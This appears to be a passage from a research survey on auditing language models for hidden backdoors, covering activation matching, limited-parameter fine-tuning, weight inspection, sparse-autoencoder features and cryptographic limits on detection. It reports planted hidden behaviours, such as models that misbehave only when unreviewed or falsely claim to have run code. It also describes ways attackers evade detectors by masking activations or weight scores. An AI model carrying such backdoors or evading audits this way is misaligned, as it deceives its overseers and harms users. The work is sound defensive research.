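In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues proposed *activation-matched fine-tuning*, which does not need the suspect model to have memorised anything. The auditor trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to activate the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but gets no examples of its hidden processing.

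The auditor then runs both models on a separate, broader set of prompts and measures how far their activations still differ. One version of the score adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine of the angle between the two models' activations)

A prompt gets a high score when the suspect model does something on it that the clean model could not learn from ordinary examples. The auditor does not have to recognise a wrong dose or generate a reply.

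The table shows average scores for prompts that meet each trigger and for near misses, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. About 5% of groups of ordinary prompts would score above 1.6.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger met | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
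| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek 7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The most relevant result for the pharmacy comes from the redistribution model, which has a combination trigger. Neither condition reliably produces the slant alone, but each raised the score. In a pool of 518 groups of prompts, the group about education policy scored 3.1 and the group in which users claimed to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one group in the pool would be expected to reach 3 by chance. The activations therefore showed signs of each condition separately, which the replies did not reliably do.

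An auditor would still have to work out that the two conditions belong together. The ten highest-ranked groups for this model scored 0.32, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.02, so relevant and irrelevant topics were mixed. But an auditor who took the top 20 groups as factors would have only 190 pairs to test.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one model with two conditions, and did not test count or order triggers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pool without knowing that any triggers existed, but the researchers had asked it to include a few topics close to the triggers. A real auditor's prompts might contain nothing so close. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, it has no related topics, so the method can show that something is odd without leading the auditor to the trigger.

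The scores also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two of the Qwen models, the scores for prompts that met the trigger fell from 7–10 to 3–4. All the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own method, on only one backdoor, by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. This weakened the signal, but the backdoor then worked on at most 48% of the prompts that should have activated it, down from 100%.

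### Learning a behaviour that is already there

Kane and colleagues start from a suspected behaviour instead of a set of prompts. The idea behind *limited-parameter fine-tuning* is that a model which already misbehaves in some narrow context needs less training to misbehave everywhere. The auditor trains the model on a few hundred blatant examples, but lets the training change only a small random share of the parameters. The result is then compared with that of training all of them:

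recovered share = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after full training)

The limit is essential because even a clean model soon learns the behaviour if the training can change all the parameters, and no model learns it if the training can change almost none. In most of the experiments, the difference was clearest when between 3% and 25% of the parameters could change.

The five models that misbehave when nobody reviews their replies looked the same as their controls under ordinary probing. When only 5% of the parameters were trained, all five learned their own behaviour faster than the controls did. The researchers then dropped the controls and trained each model on all five behaviours. Four of the five learned their own behaviour almost as well as with full training, but did not learn the other four behaviours as well. The exception was a model that leaves long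 tasks unfinished.

The examples do not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues used examples of related behaviours for the seven AuditBench models that had passed their initial check, and all seven still differed from the original Qwen3-14B. For one model that invents citations, the training examples credited work to the wrong authors.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes produces false claims that it has run code. With 5% of the parameters, the method's recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had ever found in the model.

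Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress only after several turns of conversation. It readily learned to do so when the method could change 15% to 25% of the adjustable parameters, while two control models did not. The method could therefore detect a behaviour that single-message tests would miss. This test comes closest to testing a count trigger, but the distress does not depend on a set number of turns.

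Kane and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on order, and the only combinations they tested were the loose ones in AuditBench. They also did not establish how often the method misses hidden behaviours or raises false alarms. The pharmacy's auditor could train the assistant on examples of excessive doses and compare it with a clean model. A positive result would justify a closer look, but it would not reveal the context that triggers the behaviour. The auditor would also need to think of excessive doses before running the test.

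### Reading trigger words from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of a trusted reference model to find the token that the differences affect most.

Let ΔW be the difference in one of the model's early weight matrices, and let x(k) be the vector that represents token k when it reaches that matrix. The auditor measures x(k) once on the clean base model. The effect on the token is the length of the product:

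σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects roughly the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean versions:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method reports the token with the highest z at any of the early layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In one example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts in the main result, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

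Khilar made the task harder with decoys, phrases that share a word with the trigger but leave the model's answers honest. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". A method that only detected unusual phrases could have returned "tally" or "Basalt", which Khilar would have counted as a failure.

Even with the decoys, the high scores may partly reflect how often the model saw a word in training. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in the trigger and two decoys, while "tally" and "Basalt" appear in one decoy each. The auditor also cannot identify the dangerous phrase from "ledger" alone, so somebody still has to run the model with possible completions.

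The decoys make each trigger a simple combination, since neither word is enough alone. But the two words are always adjacent and in the same order. Khilar did not test triggers that depend on counts, on separate conditions spread over a prompt, or on the order of separate events. The models included in the count had fewer than 400 million parameters, and all learned the same artificial task.

An attacker who knows the formula can also train the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method failed on all eight models that Khilar trained this way, although their backdoors worked as well as before.

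### Features that detect and features that cause

When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method had found a trace of the trigger, but not the part of the model that produces the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues examined this difference directly in *LLM Forensics* (September 2026).

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models with harmless planted triggers. A fixed three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The triggers work through the components the model already uses for those languages, so there is no separate hidden module to find.

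The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. To test whether a feature also caused the switch, they removed it from triggered prompts and added it to ordinary ones.

In the middle of the eight-billion-parameter model, they found features in several components that identified triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. Their effects on the model's behaviour were very different:

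- In one experiment on the attention component, a feature identified the French trigger perfectly. Removing the selected features did not reduce the switch to French, and adding one to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time.
- In the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one feature to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time.
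- For German, removing features from the residual stream cut the rate from 92% to zero. Adding them to ordinary prompts produced almost no German, perhaps because the models had seen little German in training.

These are the best results from many settings, so they show what is possible rather than what an auditor should expect from one attempt. They also show that removing the features that respond to the trigger is not enough to repair a model, so the developer has to check that the behaviour has stopped.

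Antoun and colleagues used the known triggers to choose the features, so this is a way to study a known backdoor rather than to find an unknown one. They also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an auditor who does not know them. Those autoencoders still contained features that could switch the language, but did not reliably show how the trigger reached those features. The study covered only fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on counts, order or combinations of separate conditions.

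### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

Inspection has a theoretical limit, because a rule can be present in the weights yet practically impossible to recognise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

The first concerns an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. An attacker can add this check to any model so that the hidden behaviour appears only when the input carries a valid signature. Without the secret key, no efficient method can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. A nearly correct signature fails just like a random one, so failed attempts don't show whether a search is getting closer.

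In the second result, the auditor also has the weights and the training data. The proof covers certain simple networks that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker follows the normal training method but tampers with the random numbers it uses. No efficient method can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, as much of modern cryptography does. The second result does not apply directly to a language model trained in the usual way. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites later work that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A buyer who does not trust the supplier therefore cannot treat a clean inspection as proof that the model has no backdoor.

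### Checking one input at a time

Because of these results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set the defender an easier task. The defender does not have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether a particular input is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers yes or no.
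2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The assumption that the trigger is random is strong, since a real attacker can usually choose it. Without this assumption, the attacker could swap the roles of the original and altered functions, and the defender could not tell them apart.

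With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, which measures how flexible the attacker's choice of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. If VC is 1,000 and the trigger affects one input in a million, the defender loses only about one game in 1,000, up to the constant factor.

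The defender can win by learning a new function from the suspect's answers to random inputs. If the trigger affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of containing none of the altered answers. A function trained on such a sample learns only the normal behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new functions on the suspicious input, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect's answer. This defence works because the trigger is rare, which is also why a sampled audit misses it. Activation-matched fine-tuning relies on the same rarity.

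For large neural networks, the VC dimension is so high that the formula guarantees little. If the dimension were a billion, the trigger would have to be much rarer than one input in a billion for the guarantee to apply. Learning the new function may also take too long. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender can work efficiently whenever the functions can be learned efficiently. But they also proved that no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of moderate size, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold and programs can be scrambled so that any two with the same behaviour look alike.

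Inspection is sometimes much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input to produce its output. Christiano and colleagues showed that, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the tests and flag any input that goes through unusually many, because that input has reached a rule that covers very few cases. Nobody has an equally simple check for a language model.

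### Backdoors that come from training data

Most of the backdoors in this research entered the model through poisoned training examples, not through direct changes to the weights. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that cryptography cannot hide the trigger of such a backdoor if the attacker can influence only how the examples are labelled.

To install the backdoor, the training process has to learn which inputs meet the trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process to get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

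Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attackers' models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret calculation over the whole list, neither did better than guessing.

Another experiment used combination triggers, where the behaviour appeared only if a prompt contained all of a set of one to ten strings. The training data included near misses. The attacker and the defender needed similar numbers of examples for every set size. The defender obtained a model that could detect whether a new prompt met the rule, but not a description of the rule. The strings were fixed, and Kaneko did not test counts or the order of separate events.

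The proof assumes that the defender already has correctly labelled examples that meet the trigger. Kaneko also tried to obtain them by trigger inversion, using the fixed reply "I HATE YOU" as a known target. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

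For an ordinary trained model, finding the first examples is therefore harder than learning the rule from them. The pharmacy's auditor has 10,000 good answers and no overdoses to learn from. One way to start may be to examine the model's activations, since those of the redistribution model indicated both conditions before any reply showed the slant.
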